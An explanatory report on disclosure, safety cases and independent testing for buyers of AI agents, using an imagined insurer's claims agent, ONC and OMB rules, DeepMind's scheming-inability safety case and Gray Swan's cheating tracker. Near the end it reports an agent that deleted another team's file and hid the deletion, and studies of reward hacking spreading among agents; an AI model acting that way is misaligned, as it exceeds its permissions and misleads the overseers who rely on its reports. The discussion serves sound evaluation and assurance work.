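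From January 2025, a certified product that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC called "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who built the tool, who paid for it, the patients it was for, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the disclosure rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

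In December 2025, when the requirement was less than a year old, ONC proposed dropping it as part of a larger deregulation package, HTI-5. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time and technical background to use the information. It said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked up, recorded or changed any of the facts. It also argued that the requirement burdened developers and that other technology companies working in healthcare did not face it.

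The California Department of Justice (2026) objected. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many Californian hospitals had told it that they relied on the seller's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said sellers kept important information secret. California argued that if some hospitals found the facts hard to use, ONC should improve the list instead of abolishing it. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, the industry group behind the medical checklist, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. That is evidence that hospitals and companies want information, but people often want information they then don't read. Neither side had good data on how hospitals had used the 31 facts.

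ONC published the final rule in October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December. ONC removed only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had planned, but it still dropped the model cards. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule ends the duties to display the facts, keep them up to date and manage the tools' risks. The $1.55 billion in the title is ONC's estimate of the savings from the entire package, so it doesn't show how much the 31 facts cost.

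Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the facts. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than clinicians on a night shift. This is a good answer to ONC's complaint about busy doctors. Similarly, an insurer's claims handlers wouldn't open a fact sheet each time they reviewed a refusal, but the manager choosing between three AI agents might read every line, and would only need to do so once per version.

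Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small one may be refused, or offered the seller's own list of facts that nobody can compare with a competitor's. If the law requires sellers to provide the facts, each buyer doesn't have to negotiate for them.

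One of the 31 facts is who paid for the tool. Nonalgorithmic illustrates why this matters with WISeR, a trial in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, will cover a treatment. Part of the companies' pay comes from the savings on refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, so they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payment scheme lowered the AI's approval rate, but a buyer would want to know about the scheme. The insurer should likewise ask whether its integrator earns more when the agent refuses a claim.

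### What the US government asks of language-model suppliers

As ONC was proposing to drop its list, another part of the same government was telling agencies to ask for documents. OMB issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires that language models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies can't judge this without information, so they must request four things from anyone who offers them a model:

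- an acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way to report outputs that break the order's principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The longer list includes the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, the types of output its filters block, benchmark scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, and system prompts.

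OMB recognises that agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, who may know less than the developer. Agencies must still ask for information when a model comes inside another product. Under the longer list, a seller that didn't develop the model discloses what it has added, such as its own instructions, filters or further training. If the insurer asked its integrator for the same disclosure, it might catch a mistake such as the 30-day rule that wrongly refuses people who were in hospital.

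OMB also wants agencies to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material" to the supplier's eligibility and payment, so that agencies can end the contract if the supplier breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem. Few private buyers have as much bargaining power as the US government, but a customer of any size can propose such a term.

The memo is weaker as a model for judging whether a product suits a task. OMB says that cards outline "all essential information" but, unlike ONC, it doesn't list the fields a card must contain, so a supplier could meet the request with a card that has little detail. The documents are also mainly for checking truthfulness and neutrality, though agencies may use them more widely when comparing offers if they announce this in advance. An agency choosing a model to process benefit applications could receive all four items and still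 not know how often the model would reject someone who qualifies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### How complete published documents are

Researchers have measured how much suppliers disclose when they are fairly free to choose. The largest of these studies is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). An AI bill of materials is a list, in a format that software can read, of what went into a model and where it came from. It covers details such as the training data, licence and documented limits. Erfan and colleagues started with 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source program to compile each model's published information into a bill of materials and score its completeness out of 100.

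The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores overstate how much useful information the files contain, because 20 of the 100 points are for required fields, such as the file's serial number, and every file had all of them. A buyer would care most about information such as evaluation results, limitations and ethical considerations. This falls under model-card documentation, where the files contained on average less than 20% of what the program looked for. Only 39% of the files named a dataset. Nearly every file had something in its description field, but Erfan and colleagues found that descriptions with real content were rare.

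These figures should be read with some caution, because the program may have missed facts that a model's developer explained in ordinary prose, and many models on Hugging Face come from hobbyists and researchers who aren't trying to sell anything. An insurer should expect more information from a commercial supplier.

Puhlfürß and colleagues closely read a much smaller set of documents. They analysed 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, along with documentation templates and earlier studies, and listed 43 things that a model's documentation should explain. They then checked ten model cards against this list. Five cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

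All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, training or evaluation, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model. Only two of the five trending cards did, so a model can evidently become popular without a risk assessment. Ten cards are too few for precise percentages, but Puhlfürß and colleagues chose half of them from cards with a good reputation, which makes the gaps more notable.

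The big commercial developers disclose more, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41. IBM, where the FactSheet began, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

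The average had been 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power and energy used in training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

Companies usually published evaluation results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to understand the method or repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

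The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, or perhaps these companies see openness as a selling point. Either would be encouraging for the insurer, because it suggests suppliers can disclose a lot and stay in business. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so effort may also explain part of the difference.

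### Choosing what to disclose

One objection is that suppliers choose which facts to publish. An integrator whose agent handles burst-pipe claims well and storm claims badly can publish only the burst-pipe results. It can also run five tests and report only the best one. The insurer would then get the wrong impression even if every number on the fact sheet were correct.

Supporters of standard facts reply that this is why the fields should be standard. A missing storm figure is easy to miss in a brochure, but a form with a row for each type of claim would show a blank, and the insurer could ask about it. The Transparency Index relies on the same idea. Wan and colleagues could show that AI21 Labs had stopped publishing its energy use only because they had asked about it the year before.

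This reply is mostly right, but it depends on the buyer having another supplier to choose. An insurer can pass over one integrator that leaves the storm row blank, but if all four leave it blank, the insurer has learned something about the market and still has no figure. This has already happened with overlap between training data and test questions, where all 13 companies fell short. A buyer acting alone can't do much about such gaps, which is the best argument for making certain fields compulsory, as ONC did for a time and as the EU's AI Act does for some documentation.

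Suppliers can also put little or nothing useful in a field, as the empty descriptions on Hugging Face show. Asking a specific question can make this harder. A supplier can answer "Describe your testing" with "extensive". But "How many valid claims did the agent see, and how many did it refuse?" requires two numbers, so an integrator that hasn't done the test has to leave the field blank or lie.

Some suppliers will lie. The California Department of Justice mentions a healthcare AI developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. A better form can't prevent lying, and the insurer would need its own tests or an independent tester to catch it. But a false number on a dated form is much easier to disprove than a promise of "industry-leading accuracy" in a brochure, and a supplier that knows this may be more careful about what it writes.

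## The view that suppliers should hand over a safety argument with conditions of use

Some safety engineers want suppliers to provide an argument as well as facts, because facts alone may not show whether a product is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the insurer could learn from a fact sheet that an agent wrongly refused 1.5% of the valid insurance claims in a test, but it wouldn't know whether the agent would be safe enough if a claims handler read every refusal, or if the agent handled only claims for broken windows. Under this approach, the supplier would make a claim about its product, give the evidence, and state the conditions of use under which the claim holds. The customer would keep to those conditions and use the supplier's argument as part of its own.

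Engineers call this kind of document a component safety case. It is suited to situations where neither party has all the relevant information. Here, the integrator has never seen the insurer's policies, and the insurer can't examine how the integrator's agent works. Companies that sell parts for chemical plants, cars and railways have standard ways of dealing with the same problem.

### How other industries sell parts

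IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that stops a tank from overflowing. The maker of a part knows how it can fail, but usually doesn't know what else is in the buyer's system, what the site conditions are or who will do the maintenance. The standard therefore requires the maker to supply a safety manual with everything the buyer needs to use the part safely.

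The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) includes a 22-item checklist for safety manuals. Its items include the part's intended uses, each way it can fail and how often, any functions buyers must not rely on for safety, and how to report a failure to the maker. Software manuals focus less on failure rates and more on interfaces and assumptions. A software designer can't foresee every use and has to assume some things about the final system, so the manual must list those assumptions.

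Many parts also come with a certificate. IEC 61508 doesn't require one, and a part with a certificate but no safety manual doesn't comply with the standard. The Association warns buyers that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case.

Carmakers' suppliers often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a suitable car, writes down its assumptions and tests the part against them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists typical assumptions, such as how quickly the part must respond and which other safety mechanisms the car will have. The carmaker then has to check that the real car meets those assumptions. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a safety manual by the chip maker Microchip, states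 that all assumptions of use "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator".

Railway engineers separate a product from the place where it will operate. The European standard for signalling electronics, EN 50129, covers both generic products and specific applications, such as the signals at one junction. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British edition, the standard is meant to help railways accept one another's approvals of generic products, but not of specific applications. The supplier of a generic product attaches "safety application conditions", which the railway must meet. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, accepts safety cases for a generic product or a generic type of application as supporting material, but requires a safety case for the specific project before it will give approval.

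### A sensor in a tank

Suppose a company sells a sensor that detects when a tank is nearly full, and a buyer wants to use it to close a valve before the tank overflows. The maker expects the sensor to develop a fault that stops it from detecting a full tank about once in a million hours. Nobody will notice the fault until the next routine test, which on average is half a test interval away. The chance that the sensor is faulty when the tank fills is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the interval. With a test every year, or every 8,760 hours, the chance is 0.000001 × 4,380, or about 1 in 230.

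| Supplier's claim | Condition of use | Buyer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses a full tank about 1 time in 230 | Someone tests it every year | Schedule the tests and keep records |
| The failure rate is about one in a million hours | The liquid stays between 0 and 60°C | Measure the temperature in the tank |
| If the sensor loses power, it signals "full" | The valve closes on that signal | Connect the valve correctly and try it |

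If the buyer tests the sensor only every five years, the chance that it misses a full tank rises to about 1 in 46, even though the sensor is the same. Even with yearly tests, the buyer can't claim 1 in 230 for the whole system, because the valve might stick. If the valve fails 1 time in 100, the system fails about 1 time in 70.

The buyer's use also determines which faults are dangerous. A sensor stuck on "full" is harmless here, since it only stops the flow. But if another buyer uses the sensor to keep a pump from running dry, the same fault could leave the pump running in an empty tank. Similarly, refusing when in doubt may suit a chatbot that people ask for medical advice, but not a claims agent.

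### A robotics firm borrows a developer's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model wasn't capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the people in charge did not intend. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* an attempt to use that safety case as a component safety case.

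They invented a customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to help write the robots' software. The firm already had a satisfactory safety case for code written by humans, so the team looked only at new risks from the agent. The firm would not accept any deaths, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million.

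The team's four members had backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. A research leader and the developer of the method they were testing supported them. Over 12 weeks, members played either the experts who build a safety argument or the manager who must decide whether to rely on it. The team mainly wanted to find out whether such a manager's understanding could be made explicit and checkable, so the lessons for AI suppliers were something of a by-product.

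DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp, for three reasons. The most basic was that it covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of the model, but RobotCorp would be buying the model without that oversight.

The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind's case covered "severe harm" but did not define it. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean losses of more than $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. A model could therefore satisfy DeepMind's claim and still cause a loss that would ruin RobotCorp.

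Finally, the case had unresolved objections. DeepMind raised some itself, and others came from an external review published in April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also thought the test results only weakly supported the claim about real use.

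One of their objections was that severe harm doesn't require a highly capable schemer. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had been trying to hide anything.

Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp study, so the study does not independently confirm the review. But the first two reasons don't depend on the reviewers' judgement of DeepMind's tests. A case about Google's own use, with a threshold suited to catastrophes, would not have fitted RobotCorp even if every test had been perfect. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

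### How the firm changed its decision

The team first planned to let all of RobotCorp use Gemini 2.5. When DeepMind's case proved unsuitable, they limited the plan to a coding agent for the product development team. They also widened the system under study to include the robots and the way the firm develops software, which let them count other protections, such as physical limits on the robots that software cannot override, checks on code before it enters a product, and a way to suspend the agent.

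They then set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. They allotted 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice, and 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and scheming. They worked out the argument only for scheming, and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they did not write. They gave no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure, and most of the evidence that the new protections would work was still "to be gathered".

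RobotCorp couldn't approve the agent on that basis, so the team instead asked the head of product development to decide whether to pay for building the protections and collecting the evidence. RobotCorp would decide about deployment later. The funding decision was much safer to make with incomplete knowledge, because the firm could stop the project at any time. Barrett and colleagues believe that real companies often reframe decisions in this way.

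The insurer could do the same by deciding whether to fund a three-month trial, in which the agent recommends a decision and a handler makes it, rather than whether to let the agent settle claims. But the study also shows that a customer may face a lot of work. After 12 weeks, a team that included safety specialists had an outline of an argument and a list of missing evidence. They had not compared the cost of the protections with the value of faster programming, which a real firm would want to do before paying for either.

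### Catastrophic thresholds and ordinary losses

OpenAI sets a threshold similar to DeepMind's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. The framework's four risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

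Suppose the insurer's agent can pay up to $2,000 per claim. If it wrongly paid the maximum on all 20,000 claims in a year, the insurer would lose $40 million, which would be disastrous for the insurer but only 4% of OpenAI's threshold. Wrongful refusals are even less likely to reach the threshold, because many households each lose a modest sum and there may be no single incident.

OpenAI has good reason to set the threshold so high, since the framework is meant to satisfy Californian and European laws about the gravest risks. But "acceptable risk" in such a document does not refer to a customer's own losses. The section on responsibilities names two OpenAI companies and gives customers no duties.

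Under the framework, when OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. The insurer needs a similar record, on a smaller scale, for wrong payments and refusals.

### What the supplier would provide

Barrett and colleagues want developers of the most advanced models to provide three things with each model:

- **Conditions of use.** The developer would list the assumptions behind its safety claim and what the customer must do to keep them true.
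- **An analysis of failures and vulnerabilities.** This would describe how the model can go wrong or come under attack, and how reliable it is, so that customers don't have to discover its weaknesses for themselves.
- **Capability data for a named version.** Customers need to know how capable a model is to judge how strong their protections must be. The results should apply to an identified configuration, so that a customer can tell when they are out of date.

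They say that suppliers in every other safety-critical market provide this kind of material and that AI developers currently don't. The external review usefully adds that developers should identify the weakest parts of their argument and say what changes would invalidate it, information a salesperson is unlikely to volunteer.

An integrator could write the same three documents for its finished product. For a claims agent, the failure analysis might start with the storm claims it often refuses, and the capability data might show how well it reads blurred photographs or repair invoices in other languages.

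### Draft conditions for the insurer

On the earlier fact sheet, the interval for the imaginary Agent 3.2's wrongful refusals ran up to 2.2%. Its integrator could use that cautious figure and claim that the agent wrongly refuses no more than 22 in 1,000 valid claims. The conditions of use might look like this:

| Condition | Insurer's duty | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives only water and glass claims, in English, for up to $2,000 | Send all other claims to handlers, and check a sample each month | The agent decides claims unlike any in its test |
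| The agent has the current policy wordings, with every exception | Update them before a new policy goes on sale | It refuses someone who was in hospital and had extra time to claim |
| A handler reads every refusal before the letter goes out | Allow enough time, and measure how many wrongful refusals handlers catch | Households receive wrongful refusals |
| The payment system enforces the $2,000 limit and pays only accounts that the policyholder has named | Set both rules where the agent can't change them | A false invoice sends money to a criminal |
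| Claims with missing documents or unreadable photographs go to a handler | Keep enough handlers on duty, including after a storm | The agent guesses |
| The insurer runs Agent 3.2 with the model and instructions named in the test report | Refuse updates until someone has checked the claim again | The evidence describes a different agent |
| The insurer reports serious errors to the integrator within five working days | Record complaints and overturned refusals | Other insurers keep using an agent with the same fault |

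An agent this far above the insurer's limit of five wrongful refusals per 1,000 might still be good enough if a handler reads its refusals. If the agent makes 22 wrongful refusals per 1,000, the handlers need to catch at least 17 of them. They would have time to read carefully, because if 18,000 of the 20,000 claims are valid, the agent would refuse at most about ten claims each working day.

But the insurer has to check whether its handlers catch 17 out of 22. The integrator can't promise that they will be careful, just as the maker of the tank sensor can't promise that the valve will close. The insurer could slip some known wrongful refusals into the handlers' work and count how many they overturn. If the handlers trust the agent too much and catch only half, 11 wrongful refusals per 1,000 will get through. That would affect 198 households a year, compared with 90 at the insurer's limit.

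Suppliers can also use conditions of use to avoid saying anything substantive about safety. If an integrator wrote "the customer must check all outputs for accuracy", even a terrible agent would be safe under that condition, but it would be pointless because the handlers would be settling every claim themselves. The insurer should accept a condition only if it can check its own compliance and complying takes much less work than the agent saves.

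### Can a general-purpose model have conditions of use?

McDermid and colleagues, who want engineers to assess risk in the setting where a system is used, doubt that suppliers can easily analyse a part without knowing its use. One of the three had advised on an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might use one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. A claims agent only handles claims, but the model inside it might also be used to write poetry and plan holidays.

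Software with many settings is difficult for a similar reason. Renesas, another maker of chips for cars, points out that the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of settings. Twenty on-off settings give more than a million configurations. A language model accepts instructions in ordinary sentences, so nobody could list all its configurations. One option Renesas describes under ISO 26262 is to verify the software as configured for the product. For an AI model, that means testing the integrator's finished agent.

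These objections are strong against a developer that wants to call its model safe for every use, but weaker against one that makes a narrow claim. Under IEC 61508, a safety manual for a configurable product must specify which combinations of parts can support a safety function, and may also specify which can't. A model developer could similarly limit its claims to the languages, document lengths and tools it has tested. A customer that wanted to use the model for anything else would at least know that the developer's evidence didn't cover it.

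McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could also describe general ways a model can go wrong and leave customers to work out the consequences. For example, a model may perform worse when its inputs differ from its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car would then ask whether road signs differ between France and Germany. The insurer might ask whether the agent's training data included enough claims from old houses with lead pipes.

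McDermid and colleagues propose making the search systematic by adapting HAZOP, a chemical engineering method in which a team applies a set of prompt words to each step of a process. For the claims agent, "omission" might suggest that it forgets to check for an exception in the policy. "Commission" might suggest that it pays a claim the householder has withdrawn, "too much" that it pays for a whole carpet when the policy covers a patch, and "other than" that it pays the wrong person. The insurer's handlers could do this in an afternoon. Linking their answers to known weaknesses of a general model is much harder, and McDermid and colleagues describe it as a subject for research.

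The railway system offers a reasonable way to divide the work. The model is like a generic product, the integrator's claims agent is like a generic application, and the agent in the insurer's office is like a specific application. The developer can describe the model's known weaknesses and the limits of its tests. The integrator knows what its agent is for, so it can use that information to write specific numerical conditions. Only the insurer can argue that the whole setup, including its handlers and payment system, is safe enough.

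This works only if the developer's information reaches the insurer. Suppose the insurer replaces the handlers who read refusals with a second AI system. If both systems use the same model, they may misread the same policy clause in the same way, and the second will approve the first one's mistake. The insurer can't guard against this unless both suppliers tell it which model their systems use.

The insurer's requirement is easier to test than those in safety cases for catastrophes. *Lessons from External Review* notes that systems capable of severe harm may need failure rates of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate just by testing a system from the outside. The insurer can use a few thousand old claims to check whether wrongful refusals stay below five in 1,000.

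## The view that independent testers should stand between supplier and customer

The integrator writes the safety argument for its own product and earns nothing unless the insurer buys the product. Some people therefore want an outside organisation to examine the product and report what it finds.

The insurer has a stake in the results too, because a wrongful refusal saves it money unless the household complains. A householder therefore has little reason to trust the insurer's tests more than the integrator's.

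An outside tester could also supply skill that most customers lack. Nobody at the insurer has tested an AI system, but a firm that had already examined 40 claims agents would know where they usually fail. One test can also serve many buyers. If a thorough test of the integrator's agent costs $100,000, the integrator's 500 customers would spend $50 million in total if each commissioned its own, or $200 each if they shared one.

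Independence is difficult to arrange because no single customer has much reason to pay for a test that 499 others will use. The supplier therefore tends to pay, which makes it the tester's client.

### What an outsider could examine

"Independent testing" can mean at least four kinds of work, and the insurer would learn something different from each.

| What the outsider examines | What the insurer would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
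|---|---|---|
| The model inside the agent, using standard tests | Whether the model often cheats or obeys instructions hidden in documents | How the finished agent behaves with the integrator's instructions and tools |
| One version of the product, against a named standard, for a certificate | Whether that version met the standard when the tester examined it | Whether it applies the insurer's own policy wordings correctly |
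| The integrator's processes, through interviews and records | Whether the integrator tests its updates and follows up complaints | How many valid claims the agent refuses |
| The agent at work in the insurer's office, with its handlers and payment system | How many valid claims it refuses, and how many of those refusals the handlers catch | Whether the result will hold after the next update |

Only a test in the insurer's own office comes close to answering its main question, and the insurer can't share that test with 499 other customers. The $200 price is for a shared test, which gives less specific evidence.

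### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test individual deployments. Singapore later used lessons from the pilot in its starter kit. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

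The testers examined applications already in real use. The Foundation chose these because most testing work elsewhere concerned the safety of the underlying models.

The wishes of participants collected in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* indicate what they found hard. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Otherwise, if one tester reports that an agent wrongly refuses 1.5% of valid claims and another reports 3% for a rival agent, an insurer can't tell whether the first agent is better or was just tested on easier claims.

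Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, another testing firm, wanted formal accreditation for testers and their methods. Established testing firms would probably benefit from such a scheme, but a customer that can't test an AI system will also struggle to judge a tester. Another complaint was that tests are costly and complex to arrange, particularly for the organisations that outside testing is supposed to help, those without much expertise in language models.

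The pilot was designed to learn from practitioners, so it is good evidence that such pairings can work, but not that they prevent failures. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, the sandbox aims to connect deployers with specialist testers, lower the barriers to testing and help the testing market grow. Companies in the sandbox test against shared benchmarks, which could ease Jia's problem for risks common to many applications.

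### Examining how a company built its system

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies accountants' distinction between audit and assurance to AI. An audit checks a company's records against what it did, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. The paper presents a prototype set of materials for an outside assessor, who would ideally assess a system at several points in its life.

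The assessor first identifies people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to members of the public it affects. Interviews cover each stage, starting with whether AI was worth using and ending with how the company monitors the system after release. The assessor also collects data, code and documents.

A grid then describes four levels of practice on each topic, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. An integrator might earn a high process grade for studying how claims handlers work, and a low outcome grade because its agent still doubles their paperwork. From these grades the assessor works out one of four overall results:

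1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first result is a clever addition because a supplier that withholds its records can't get a vague pass, and buyers who see that result know to ask why the records were withheld.

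Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. One employee traced the project to the business's "aggressiveness" in wanting to show that it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for", problems that testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed.

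The other system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. A staff member who would use it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The same person doubted that those people would understand the interview questions, which is a problem for a method intended to include them.

But Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, documents or performance results, so the trials covered only the process half of the prototype. An insurer could read a similar report on its integrator and still not know how many wrongful refusals there were. Kim and colleagues note that outsiders often can't get such information unless the law requires it.

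They also interviewed six experts after a ten-minute presentation. The experts mostly found the approach sound, and three suggested changes for companies that, like the integrator, build on someone else's model. One of the three, a lawyer at a large carmaker, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could gain if demand for such assessments grows.

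### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, to insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for companies that want help with AIUC-1, puts the total at 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

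According to the audit firm Sensiba, a company that wants the certificate first agrees with an accredited auditor which product or agent the assessment will cover. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the next three steps. AIUC's own team helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent for invented facts, hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Finally, the auditor independently judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Auditors review the company's controls every year, and the technical tests take place at least every quarter.

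These tests would be useful to the insurer, whose staff lack the specialist skill to attack an agent with false invoices. The summary of the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, mentions thousands of simulated attacks. A pass would be decent evidence that a claimant can't easily trick the agent, though it wouldn't show much about how the agent treats an honest claim for storm damage.

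Buyers could easily read more into the certificate than that. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises it as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". But an insurer with a limit on wrongful refusals still needs to know how often the agent makes them. It should ask for the full audit report, about 100 pages long, and check that the report covers Agent 3.2 with the model, tools and data it would be buying. If the integrator updates its agent every month, two or three new versions could appear between quarterly tests.

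The company seeking the certificate pays for it. Companies also paid the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis, and that arrangement contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC has further reasons to want a company to pass, because it helped that company prepare and may sell that company insurance.

Supporters reply that insurance gives the tester a financial stake, since AIUC can lose money when a certified agent fails. This is a good answer for failures such as a $2,000 payment to a criminal on a false invoice, because somebody will notice the loss and may claim for it. But a household that accepts a wrongful refusal never makes a claim, so the insurance gives AIUC little reason to look for that error.

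### Gray Swan's tracker

A tester can avoid some of these problems by choosing the products itself and publishing whatever it finds. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on this principle, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The company promises to run its benchmarks on each new model release and publish every result. It keeps the test items private.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent under pressure to clear a backlog of claims might similarly mark difficult ones as withdrawn.

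Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, so a sales brochure needs to name the exact model, not just "Gemini".

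The insurer can't reliably forecast 160 cases of cheating a year by multiplying 0.8% by 20,000 claims, because none of Gray Swan's scenarios is the insurer's job. The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model would also score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled claims work, the average would greatly understate the insurer's risk.

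An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 17 experiments with six advanced models. In the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An integrator that lets its agents read one another's past decisions could get far more cheating than a test of one agent working alone suggests.

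The tracker is still useful for shortlisting models. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the argument for taking small offences seriously. The tracker's figures don't prove this, but a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is hard to dismiss. If an integrator wants to build a payment agent on a model near the bottom, the insurer should ask for evidence that its controls prevent cheating. The insurer should also look at the tracker's separate benchmark for hidden instructions, which is more relevant to its worry about false invoices.

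Gray Swan has commercial interests too. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* markets pre-release testing to developers of advanced models, and the tracker ranks models from such developers. Publishing every result makes favouritism harder, but outsiders can't fully check the scores because the test items are private.

### Payment, access and weak methods

Outside assessment can also fail if lawmakers design it badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An insurance law could fail in the same way if it required auditors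 to check whether an AI claims agent was polite but not whether it refused valid claims.

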